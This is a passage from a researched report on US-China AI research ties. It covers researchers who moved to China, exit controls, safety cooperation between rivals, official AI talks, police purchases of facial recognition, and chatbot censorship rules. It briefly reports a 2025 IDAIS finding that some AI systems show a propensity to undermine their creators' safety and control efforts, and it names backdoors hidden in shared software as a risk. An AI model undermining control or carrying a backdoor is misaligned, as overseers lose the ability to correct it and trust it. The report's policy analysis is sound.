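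In TechRadar's *DeepSeek and the coming AI Cambrian explosion*, Goertzel still prefers open collaboration to "nationalistic silos", but he now asks for more than open code. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (2026), he argued that if a single faction can capture the infrastructure for AGI, it very probably will. His main example was OpenAI, where he thinks commercial pressure overcame a nonprofit mission. He proposes spreading control among many parties and giving a foundation governing powers that nobody can revoke. This is a better answer than the one from 2009, especially if the computers are in several countries. But a foundation's rules cannot protect an engineer in China from an order by the Chinese government.

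The 2009 answer was never tested in Xiamen, because de Garis retired in 2010, a year before the project was due to end. By 2012 he was making home videos of lectures on advanced mathematics and physics (Danaylov, *Hugo de Garis on AI*, 2012). His method of assembling thousands of small networks by hand has had no obvious influence on today's leading AI systems, which engineers train as large networks.

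Goertzel moved on to Hong Kong, which then had much more autonomy from Beijing. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) describes a two-year project there to have OpenCog control a video game character in a simple world made of blocks. The Hong Kong government and Goertzel's own company paid for it. According to his personal website, he was living in the city full time by 2013. He moved to the Seattle area in 2020 (TWIML AI, *Ben Goertzel*).

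### Song-Chun Zhu's return to Beijing

Song-Chun Zhu moved in the opposite direction in the same year. He grew up in Ezhou, a city in central China, and earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1996. He joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002 and a year later shared the Marr Prize, the highest honour in computer vision, for work on breaking images down into meaningful parts. In 2020 he left UCLA to lead Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US* reported that he would also help set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with support from the city and central governments.

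Zhu gave his reasons in a Guardian profile published in September 2025. According to Thao and Ngo (2025), in *‘I have to do it’*, he had once called the United States the "cathedral of science" but went back to China in search of stronger support. NDTV's *Leading AI Expert Song-Chun Zhu Relocates To China Amid US-China Tech Rivalry*, which draws on the same profile, says that American suspicion of China had made it harder for him to collaborate and raise money, while Beijing offered him resources he could not find elsewhere. He also had a family connection to China, as his daughter Zhu Yi, a figure skater, had already begun to compete for the country.

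He also wanted to pursue a different kind of AI. In a January 2025 interview, which CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarises in English, Zhu argues that China should not simply follow the American focus on large language models, which need enormous amounts of data and computing power. He wants it to explore several approaches at once, including models of human cognition and systems that learn from "small data". De Garis and Goertzel had also gone to China with unfashionable methods, but Zhu presents independence from American trends as a national cause as well as a scientific one. He describes the competition as a struggle over who controls the narrative.

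According to the summary at the top of NDTV's article, China's relaxed data laws also attracted Zhu. This fits badly with a research programme that is supposed to need little data. It would also be an awkward defence for a computer vision expert, because weak privacy rules help police surveillance as much as they help science.

American critics were most troubled that the US government had funded Zhu's earlier work, including several large projects at UCLA paid for by the Pentagon's research agencies. In January 2024, the House Select Committee on the CCP demanded to know why federal agencies had given about $30 million to a scientist who, it said, had also held posts in China and joined one of its talent programmes. The committee believed American taxpayers had trained a leader of China's AGI effort.

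The $30 million is what the United States spent, not what China gained, and the same is true of the committee's later figure for joint papers. The money paid for research that UCLA mostly published, and for training many students who stayed in America. Zhu took his own expertise to Beijing, including knowledge of how to run a large laboratory, and no funding rule can make a scientist leave that behind. Stricter disclosure rules might have exposed his Chinese posts earlier. But if scrutiny helped drive him away, as he suggests, earlier scrutiny might only have made him leave sooner.

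### The American laboratories in Beijing

American companies could not appeal to family or homeland, so they defended their Chinese laboratories by saying that science has no borders. When Google announced its AI China Center in Beijing in December 2017, Fei-Fei Li, a chief scientist at the company, wrote that "AI and its benefits have no borders". The argument works well for published research. ResNet, from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, helped researchers everywhere, and would also have done so if the same people had developed it in Seattle.

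In July 2019 Peter Thiel, whose company Palantir works extensively for the Pentagon, called Google "treasonous" for allegedly working with the Chinese military and not the American one. He wanted the FBI and the CIA to investigate. Google's staff had recently protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that could help with drone strikes. Steven Mnuchin, then the treasury secretary, said he and President Trump had met Google's chief executive and found no evidence that the company was working with the Chinese government or military, the Los Angeles Times reported. Critics accused Thiel of stirring up tension with China to benefit his own business.

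Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Peter Thiel, told CNBC that supporting AI research at Chinese universities essentially served the government because "everything in China is the government". This broader claim did not depend on the existence of a secret military contract.

Elsa Kania, then an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought this was an oversimplification. She said many Chinese companies are not eager to work with the armed forces because doing so does not help them compete for customers. Her colleague Kara Frederick was more worried and pointed to the government's powers under the National Intelligence Law.

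Kania discusses what companies want, while Frederick discusses what they can refuse. Lonsdale is closer to the truth if he means that nobody can count on keeping something from the state, but he is wrong if he means that the state runs everything. The risk of losing control of research was small for Google as long as its Beijing staff did basic research and published the results. It would have grown if they had worked on unpublished methods or products.

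The comparison with the American military was a distraction. Frederick argued that people in the United States can refuse to work for their government, and that this freedom is a strength of the American system. Jack Poulson had used that freedom when he resigned from Google over Project Dragonfly, a plan for a censored Chinese search engine. He wanted technology workers to demand full information about how any project would affect human rights. That would be a better test than loyalty for a corporate laboratory in Beijing, but the staff there would find it much harder to protest in public.

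Huang Yasheng, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted that military-civil fusion existed and wanted safeguards, but not a complete break. He thought American researchers could influence Chinese ones by involving them in discussions of ethics. He also told the Los Angeles Times that disengagement would be especially harmful because China was ahead in AI, a reason that would not hold in 2026.

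Google's centre did not last, and Amazon also shut an AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2025. Google had left China once before, in 2010, when it withdrew its search engine over censorship and cyberattacks. Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer of Microsoft suggested at the time that Google was overreacting, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window open* (2026).

Microsoft is the most important American company still doing AI research in Beijing, though AsiaOne describes a five-year retreat affecting at least 15 of its branch offices in China. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory did not work on facial recognition or quantum computing, and did not hire from universities linked to the Chinese military. These self-imposed limits address much of what human rights campaigners object to, and by setting them, Microsoft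 admits that the nature of the work and the choice of partners matter even in basic research.

On 28 September 2026 Microsoft appointed Qi Zhang to head its Asia-Pacific research and development group in Beijing, as Caijing's *微软亚太研发集团主席换届 张祺博士接任* (2026) reported. Zhang has worked closely with Microsoft's Asian research laboratory to turn its ideas into products, and he founded a search advertising team that brought in more than $10 billion over nine years. His career suggests that the laboratory contributes to Microsoft's business as well as publishing research for the world. Shareholders therefore have a commercial reason to want to keep people like him, apart from any argument for international scientific collaboration.

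The company is also building up research elsewhere in Asia. On the same day, Microsoft Research published *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026) to mark the first anniversary of its Singapore lab, where staff can work with the region's universities and companies without living under Chinese law.

### What exit controls change

De Garis and Zhu said they went to China for money and to get away from the American grant system. Zhu also wanted the freedom to try something other than language models. Goertzel admired the students and found less prejudice against AGI. Family ties helped bring Zhu back, though Goertzel expected such ties to keep many Westerners from moving there. Google and Goertzel argued that open publication would spread the benefits of research done in China to other countries.

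In 2026 China tightened its exit controls on AI specialists, which can require them to get permission before leaving the country or forbid them to leave. The controls do little to weaken the financial argument for working in China, because they do not reduce a laboratory's funding. They also do not stop researchers from pursuing unfashionable ideas, but that attraction had already faded because the leading Chinese companies build large language models too. Zhu had to argue against following American fashion, so Chinese funders were not as free of it as Goertzel had hoped.

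A foreign professor would still find excellent students in China, but Goertzel's plan to end their isolation depended on sending them to conferences and laboratories abroad. Some might now be unable to go, or might avoid sensitive projects so that they can still travel.

A scientist with a parent in Hubei and a child in California needs to be able to travel in both directions. China's exit controls make moving back harder for the people who have the strongest reasons to return and whom Beijing most wants to attract.

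The controls weaken the argument from openness more than any other. Code can still cross the border in seconds, but the people who understand it may have to stay, so more of the practical advantage remains with the state that restricts their travel. Links with the international research community also matter less when researchers on one side need permission to attend its meetings.

De Garis told Nason in 2007 that China's success would depend on whether it could keep the talented researchers it attracted. He had seen Japan attract Westerners in the 1990s and then lose nearly all of them, and he thought China would have to win their loyalty with good pay and political freedom. Exit controls can keep researchers in the country without good pay or political freedom, but they also give those still deciding a reason not to come. Goertzel was free to try Xiamen for a summer, move to Hong Kong for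 a better project, and later go home to the United States. Anyone with similar plans now has reason to find out before signing a contract whether the job could mean needing official permission to leave China.

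## The case for keeping scientific exchange and AI safety work open

People oppose a broad break with Chinese science for different reasons. Some think that open research benefits everybody, and democracies most of all. Others object that Chinese scientists are not agents of their government and should not have to answer for it. Many who work on AI safety argue that an accident with a powerful system could harm every country, so researchers must cooperate to prevent one even when their governments are hostile to each other. The three arguments are independent, and each supports keeping a different set of collaborations open.

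### Open science and who gains from it

In late 2018 the physicist Yangyang Cheng, in *How to Be a Chinese Scientist without Being China's Scientist*, asked contributors to the online magazine ChinaFile how the world could work with Chinese scientists without encouraging espionage or the abuse of technology. One contributor replied that knowledge is "inherently open, not owned", so visa limits would do little to stop it from spreading. The contributor added that the United States had more to lose than to gain by keeping Chinese researchers out, because it produced more scientific knowledge than any other country. Another thought that democracies had an advantage in recruitment, because the money Beijing offered overseas scientists was not always enough and tighter ideological control shocked many who returned.

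Since then, China has come to contribute more papers than any other country to some of the leading AI conferences. This makes it harder to base the case for openness on American leadership, but it also means that Americans have more to learn from Chinese colleagues. Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomacy over military force, makes this point in China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026). He warns that the Pentagon's list could cut American researchers off from some of the world's most productive institutions. China Daily is state-run and has an obvious interest in quoting American critics of the list, though Simon's point doesn't depend on where it appeared.

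The case for openness is strongest for published results and weaker for tacit knowledge, which people can keep to themselves. It also assumes that both sides are open, but Chinese researchers who need permission to travel cannot visit foreign colleagues as easily as they can host them. General arguments about science cannot establish whether democracies gain the most from openness, because that depends on what they have lost by restricting exchange.

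### Chinese scientists and their government

The title of Cheng's discussion distinguishes a Chinese scientist from "China's scientist". The first contribution begins with "The motherland needs you", a slogan from the website of the Thousand Talents Plan, Beijing's main programme for recruiting scientists abroad. Its author objects to the idea that a scientist's highest calling is to serve the nation, whichever government promotes it. Most Chinese scientists, like scientists elsewhere, choose their work out of curiosity and concern for their careers. The authorities should prosecute those who steal secrets, but a few such cases do not justify suspecting everyone who trains abroad and goes home.

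History gives reason not to assume that Chinese scientists all share their government's aims. Many leaders of Chinese science in the 1950s had earned advanced degrees in the United States or Europe and returned to help rebuild the country. Their patriotism did not protect them from the anti-rightist campaigns or the Cultural Revolution, when scientists were among the most persecuted groups in China.

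But the opening contribution also concedes that Chinese scientists who work on dual-use technology contribute to "state aggression and their own oppression", and that they lack the ability to dissent or disobey. This concession matters because the House Select Committee on the CCP bases its case on what a Chinese colleague could refuse to do, whatever the colleague's loyalties. The argument about individuals is therefore strong against visa bans and suspicion based on ancestry, but much weaker against rules about institutions.

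Some scientists do act for the state. *Picking Flowers, Making Honey*, a report on the Chinese military's ties to foreign universities, found that the armed forces sent more than 2,500 of their scientists abroad to study or work in a decade. Its author, a more security-minded contributor to the discussion, nevertheless warned against stigmatising Chinese people and wanted governments to focus on the organisations that recruit and direct scientists.

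### Why accidents are everyone's problem

The safety argument for openness applies even between rivals that distrust each other. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. US officials did not think Soviet engineers were independent of their government, but an accidental Soviet launch could have killed Americans. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this example to explain why a leading country might give technology away. The exchange worked because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

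Countries tend to do too little AI safety work on their own. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, explains that a safer AI system is a global public good. A country that delays a model to test it bears all the losses from the delay, but every country benefits from the reduced danger. If several countries also hope to profit from being first, each has another reason to test less. Governments overcame a similar problem when they agreed to protect the ozone layer, although giving up a family of chemicals was a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead in AI might be.

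Chinese institutions take part in safety research. 80,000 Hours lists the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a group at Peking University among those publishing on the safety of advanced systems. It also says that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has promoted international coordination at its conferences. That academy is on the US Entity List, so a rule that restricts collaboration according to the partner institution can exclude people who organise safety work.

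A foreigner who joins a Chinese company to work on safety faces a harder choice than one who writes a paper with a Chinese professor. 80,000 Hours suggests employers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, but warns that the job could do substantial harm, because the researcher might only speed up the company's progress and worsen the AI race. It advises people to join teams whose leaders already care about the risks, since attitudes are hard to change from below. The advice is sensible, but an outsider may struggle to identify those leaders.

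### A risk test in place of a ban

Brookings proposes a middle position it calls "rebalancing". This means weighing the drawbacks and benefits of collaborating with Chinese researchers and institutions, while considering the different ways knowledge passes between collaborators. Brookings expects that this will often not result in complete disengagement. Governments would assess the risks together with universities, companies and laboratories, because officials working alone could misjudge both the dangers and the benefits.

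A researcher needs more specific questions to apply such a test. Bucknall and colleagues describe official guidance that already asks academics to consider whether the results could be misused, whether the partner has military links, and whether sanctions or export controls apply. The security-minded contributor to Cheng's discussion would also ask what China wants from the collaboration and who will end up using the research. By these criteria, work with little potential for misuse and a partner without police or military customers would usually go ahead, while research on weapons or surveillance with a supplier to the security forces would not. Most AI research falls between these two cases.

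Another contributor would also consider how a partner treats its own people. Cornell's School of Industrial and Labor Relations suspended an exchange with Renmin University in Beijing over repeated violations of academic freedom, a problem that a test for military risk alone would not have detected.

Suppose an American group and computer scientists at Fudan University want to measure how often language models give false medical advice in Chinese and in English. Each group has language skills the other lacks. They would publish their questions and results, and neither would need inside access to the other's models. Provided the Fudan group itself does no work for the armed forces, the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

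Suppose American and Peking University researchers want to test whether an unreleased American model can break into the control systems of a power grid. A realistic test would reveal weaknesses in an actual grid and give the Chinese researchers access to the model. That project should not go ahead, but the two groups could still use invented systems and public models to study how to tell whether such tests are reliable.

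The Pentagon's Section 1286 list would lead to almost the opposite decisions. Fudan is on the list, so the Pentagon could not fund the medical project without an exception. Peking University was still not on it after the July 2026 update, so the list would not stop the second project, though other rules might well do so. A risk test is better targeted than a list of institutions, but the House committee's complaint that universities apply such tests badly still needs an answer. Brookings wants governments to help universities apply them, which would require staff who understand both AI and Chinese institutions.

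### What safety researchers can share

Sharing safety research can carry risks. One of the best-known safety techniques, training a language model on people's ratings of its answers, improved models' performance as well as their behaviour. An American laboratory that shared such a technique with a Chinese one might therefore help it build a stronger product.

Bucknall and colleagues examine four risks of cooperating with a rival:

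- The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing the knowledge.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks.
- It could give a hostile partner the chance to cause damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then consider these risks in four areas of safety work. For each area, the table gives an example of cooperation, the main danger, and a way to reduce it.

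| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware and security systems, or a partner hides a backdoor | Check only agreed facts, publish the code and reward people who find flaws |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country shapes the standards to suit itself | Avoid sensitive subjects such as national security procedures |
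| Infrastructure | Building shared software or a shared computing centre | A partner uses the computers to develop harmful systems | Share general testing software first |
| Evaluations | Testing models for false or biased answers | Tests of dangerous abilities show how to improve them | Keep to subjects that do not involve secrets |

The study finds verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means confirming a developer's claim. If a laboratory says it trained a model on a particular collection of data, a good method would let an inspector check this without learning anything else. The study compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols are safe to share because they mostly record what both sides already know.

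Evaluations are riskier because a good test has to bring out a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A testing team that shared a new technique like this would also be sharing a way to make models more capable. But some evaluation work is safe enough, such as checking whether a model saw the test questions during training.

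Chinese and American AI safety researchers already write papers together. According to the study, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers had no foreign authors. Joint papers are an example of what the study calls collaboration, in which people work toward a goal together. Coordination requires less, because people agree on a goal and then pursue it separately. For instance, two governments could agree to secure their most powerful models against theft without showing each other how they do it.

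The paper does not measure the benefits of cooperation, so its ranking shows which areas are less dangerous to share, not which would prevent the most accidents. Sharing information that both sides already have, for example, carries little risk but may not make anyone much safer. Proposed methods for verifying computing power were still at an early stage in 2025, and a determined government could try to tamper with the hardware.

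The four risks also leave out lock-in, the possibility that AI could help make one-party rule permanent. If researchers find a way to make an AI system reliably obey its owner, accidents become less likely, but the system also becomes a more dependable tool for a repressive ruler. Someone who worries about lock-in has good reason to share verification methods with Chinese researchers and to be more careful with techniques for controlling models.

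### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Senior Chinese and Western scientists have tried to agree on the dangers of AI at unofficial meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, has also taken part, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Participants do not negotiate for their governments.

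Participants at the first IDAIS meeting, in England in 2023, called for global action on AI safety. In Beijing the following year, participants recommended "red lines" that AI development should not cross. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting that September, is more specific, urging governments to prepare for AI emergencies, encourage national safety institutes, adopt a framework requiring developers to give safety assurances, and support independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants agreed that some existing AI systems showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

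Some later decisions resemble these recommendations. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that year, and a Chinese government framework published in 2025 recognised the danger of losing control of AI. But the two presidents had already discussed AI in 2023, and companies and officials had other reasons to act, so the timing is weak evidence that the dialogues caused any of these decisions.

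Their influence on research is easier to trace. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting as one reason for considering cooperation on verification. But their study came partly from people involved in the dialogues, since Bengio was a co-author and two other authors worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises them.

Larger groups of scientists have also reached agreement. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first Singapore Consensus, a list of shared research priorities, in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing the risk of losing control of AI and building secure facilities for testing it among its priorities. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe another joint project, a review of the scientific evidence, as the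 largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. The American and Chinese governments were among the 30 that took part in its interim edition in 2024. These documents give researchers common terms and a shared reading of the evidence, but laboratories are not required to follow them.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done, while the Americans saw them mainly as a channel for managing AI risks.

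Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to a Fudan University commentary citing Reuters, trade negotiators on both sides were now mainly in charge of the subject. These negotiators meet often, which makes them a reliable channel, but they may treat safety as something to bargain over alongside chips and tariffs.

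The new talks had begun by the time Xi arrived in Washington in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the same time. After the summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. CBS News (2026), in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, reported that both governments had confirmed the channel, but saw no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Bucknall and colleagues had recommended work on these questions the year before, as a subject rivals could discuss without revealing secrets.

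On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China also expected to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). General advice on running tests would be fairly safe to share, unlike methods for bringing out a model's most dangerous abilities.

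The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a more concrete result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second promise is much narrower, because it would allow a machine to choose targets in a small operation or within a large one that a human had started. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained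 how the agreement would work.

The talks have not loosened the restrictions on research or technology. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The US government has also been cautious in wider forums. It took part in a United Nations dialogue on AI governance only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

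### Beijing's own case against the curbs

The Chinese government argues that research restrictions are discriminatory and bad for science everywhere. When the Pentagon expanded its list in July, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of having "politicized, weaponized and instrumentalized" scientific cooperation, according to *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), a report in the state-run China Daily. The ministry demanded fair treatment for Chinese institutions and promised "necessary measures" to protect them, but the report gives no details of these measures.

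Xi made a similar case to Trump in September. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) that he said the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together against its misuse.

This position is hard to reconcile with Beijing's policies. Its recruiters tell scientists abroad that the motherland needs them, military-civil fusion connects universities with the armed forces, and exit controls restrict the exchanges that the ministry calls normal. Brookings adds that China's drive for technological self-reliance has sped up its withdrawal from parts of the international technology system.

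Fred Teng, who heads the America China Public Affairs Institute, asked in comments to China Daily whether Washington wanted to prevent identifiable military uses, slow down Chinese science or simply reduce contact. The Pentagon says it wants to stop unauthorised transfers of technology. Listing whole universities would be easier to defend if the aim were to slow Chinese science in general, but the government would then need to argue for that aim openly.

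### Whether Chinese participants can speak freely

Critics of scientific dialogue object that Chinese participants cannot publicly contradict their government or commit it to anything. A statement they sign might therefore contain only what Beijing was already willing to accept. It could also make China look cautious to other countries while its companies carried on as before.

The problem of commitment applies to both sides, since Hinton cannot bind Washington and Yao cannot bind Beijing. Trump kept rejecting guardrails even after many prominent Western scientists had asked for them. Unofficial meetings can still prepare for official ones by working out what an agreement would have to contain and how to verify it. Soviet scientists could not speak freely either, yet American and Soviet experts jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions, which helped the two governments make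 progress on arms control.

Chinese researchers' closeness to the state can be useful. 80,000 Hours notes that those working on AI governance are usually at state-backed institutions, which may have direct relationships with government departments. Such a researcher might be unable to criticise a policy at a conference in Venice but able to explain a danger to the officials who write future policies. Foreign participants can't easily find out whether those conversations happen.

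Limits on speech do the most damage when the purpose of an exchange is to get the participants' opinions. We would learn little from a Chinese signature on a statement about mass surveillance, because public debate about the subject is so restricted in China. But if Chinese researchers co-author a method for checking how a laboratory trained a model, American engineers can look for flaws in it themselves, even if the co-authors cannot speak freely.

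## How far the Chinese state steers AI research

A government can influence what scientists study, restrict what they and their products say in public, or take over a discovery or a company. People who argue about whether Beijing "controls" Chinese AI often have different powers in mind. There is strong evidence that the party-state limits what people and chatbots in China can say, and in 2026 it showed that it could prevent a foreign takeover of a company. The evidence that officials decide what researchers work on is weaker, especially for private companies.

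### Grants and police contracts

The simplest way for the state to steer research is to fund it. This affects university scientists most, because so many of their grants come from programmes that follow national plans. The 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 Xi Jinping urged officials to mobilise national resources to spread AI through the economy. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang describes how such signals push local governments, banks, companies and research institutions in the same direction through subsidies, state-backed finance, procurement and grants. But these goals are too broad to determine which problem a professor works on. A researcher can present work on language models, robots or medical images as serving the plan.

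Government agencies also steer research as customers. A company that wants police contracts will work on what police departments buy, even if no official tells it to. The most careful attempt to measure this is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities suppress unrest, and whether police purchases in turn help the companies that make the technology.

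The economists combined several sets of records. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global database that extracts events from news reports. The finance ministry's procurement database held nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and they identified 28,023 of them as contracts between public security agencies and makers of facial recognition. In one, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. Because companies have to register new software with the industry ministry, the economists could also count each firm's products.

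The researchers first compared each prefecture, a unit of local government usually centred on a city, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, police purchases of facial recognition software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs.

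The link between protests and camera purchases could mislead, because a booming city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. The economists therefore used the weather to identify unrest that had nothing to do with a city's economy or politics. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can change the chance of a protest in a given city, but it should not otherwise affect what the police there buy in the next quarter. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors from 18 weather measures, combined with each other and with an indicator of unrest elsewhere. Purchases rose even more after unrest that the weather predicted, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

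To find out whether the technology works, Beraja and colleagues estimated how unrest depends on the weather and on what the police already own. Leaving out the control variables, their model is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI)

where "AI" is the stock of facial recognition that local police had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" measures how far conditions favoured unrest. In the baseline estimate, b is about 0.92 and c is about −0.23. Weather that favours protest therefore has about a quarter less effect where the police own one standard deviation more of the technology than average. Where police had bought more software and cameras together, the effect fell by about half. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools made no detectable difference, which suggests that the result is not simply due to better-run cities buying more technology.

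The companies gained as well. Within two years of winning a first police contract in a place with above-average unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. One possible reason is that police contracts give companies access to large amounts of data, which they can use to develop other products.

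The evidence that facial recognition suppresses unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads police to buy it. Although the weather is random, police purchases are not, so some other feature of the places that bought most could explain why they had fewer protests. The baseline estimate of facial recognition's effect on unrest is also only weakly significant. Contracts do not record why the police wanted the software, so the economists infer a political motive from the timing. Their unrest figures come from news reports about a heavily censored country, although they got similar results for events of differing political sensitivity.

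Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. Only 14 per cent of the 7,837 facial recognition firms they identified won a police contract. The data end before chatbots became popular, and they do not show whether the boom in facial recognition drew people and money away from other research.

The main analysis leaves out contracts with the central and provincial governments. It therefore covers local police departments reacting to local trouble. Their purchases could shape an industry without anyone in Beijing setting its research agenda.

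### The duty to help the intelligence services

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017) gives the state a claim on what researchers know. In an English translation it begins, "Any organization or citizen shall support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work", and adds that this must be "in accordance with the law". The duty applies to students and private companies as much as to state laboratories. Much of the American case against research ties with China depends on how far this duty extends.

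The Cipher Brief's opinion article *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) reads Article 7 most broadly, as an announcement that the party would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. It also argues that the law harmed Beijing because other countries began to scrutinise all Chinese citizens and companies. On a narrower reading, people must help with lawful requests but need not seek out secrets, and the words "in accordance with the law" limit what officials can ask. Huawei's lawyers took this position in 2018, when they told American regulators that Chinese law did not let officials order companies to plant backdoors in their equipment.

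The rest of the law makes the narrower reading hard to rely on. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare notes that the authorities can detain or punish anyone who "obstructs" intelligence work, but the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from merely failing to help. Intelligence work can involve open or secret information and serve almost any national interest, including economic development, so it could easily cover an unpublished method for training a model. The US counterintelligence centre warned American companies that Chinese laws might also compel their local Chinese employees to assist (NCSC 2023).

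The exact wording of the 2017 intelligence law may matter less than both sides suppose. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, the law codified existing practice, though it also added new principles. Security officers could already ask for help before 2017, and a scientist who wanted to refuse could not count on an independent court then or now.

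China's National Intelligence Law is good evidence of what officials can demand, but it does not show how often they demand it. Article 7 also requires people to keep secret whatever they learn about intelligence work, so outsiders would rarely hear about an order to an AI laboratory even if such orders were common. The law does not steer research in the ordinary sense, because an engineer can choose a subject freely for years before anyone asks for the results.

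### What a chatbot may say

Since August 2023, companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public have had to follow the Interim Measures for generative AI. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the requirements. Article 4 obliges providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment before launch and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Providers must also make sure their training data are lawful, and prevent illegal answers by screening them and retraining the model.

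A technical standard issued in 2024 turned this into a numerical test. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 questions covering the prohibited risks, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The company also had to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not pass by blocking every political subject.

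The regulator also checks services after launch. Pan and Xu describe audits by specialised teams that concentrated on political questions, and a campaign between April and July 2025 in which several companies strengthened their filters. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

Training a model to refuse is unreliable, so companies add separate filters. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested five services, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, in March 2025, using 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The researchers intercepted the traffic between the services and their own computers to see where blocking took place. Some filters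 stopped a question before the model answered it, while others acted on web searches or on the answer itself. The services blocked questions very consistently, but answers less consistently. They sometimes sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer before an error message replaced it.

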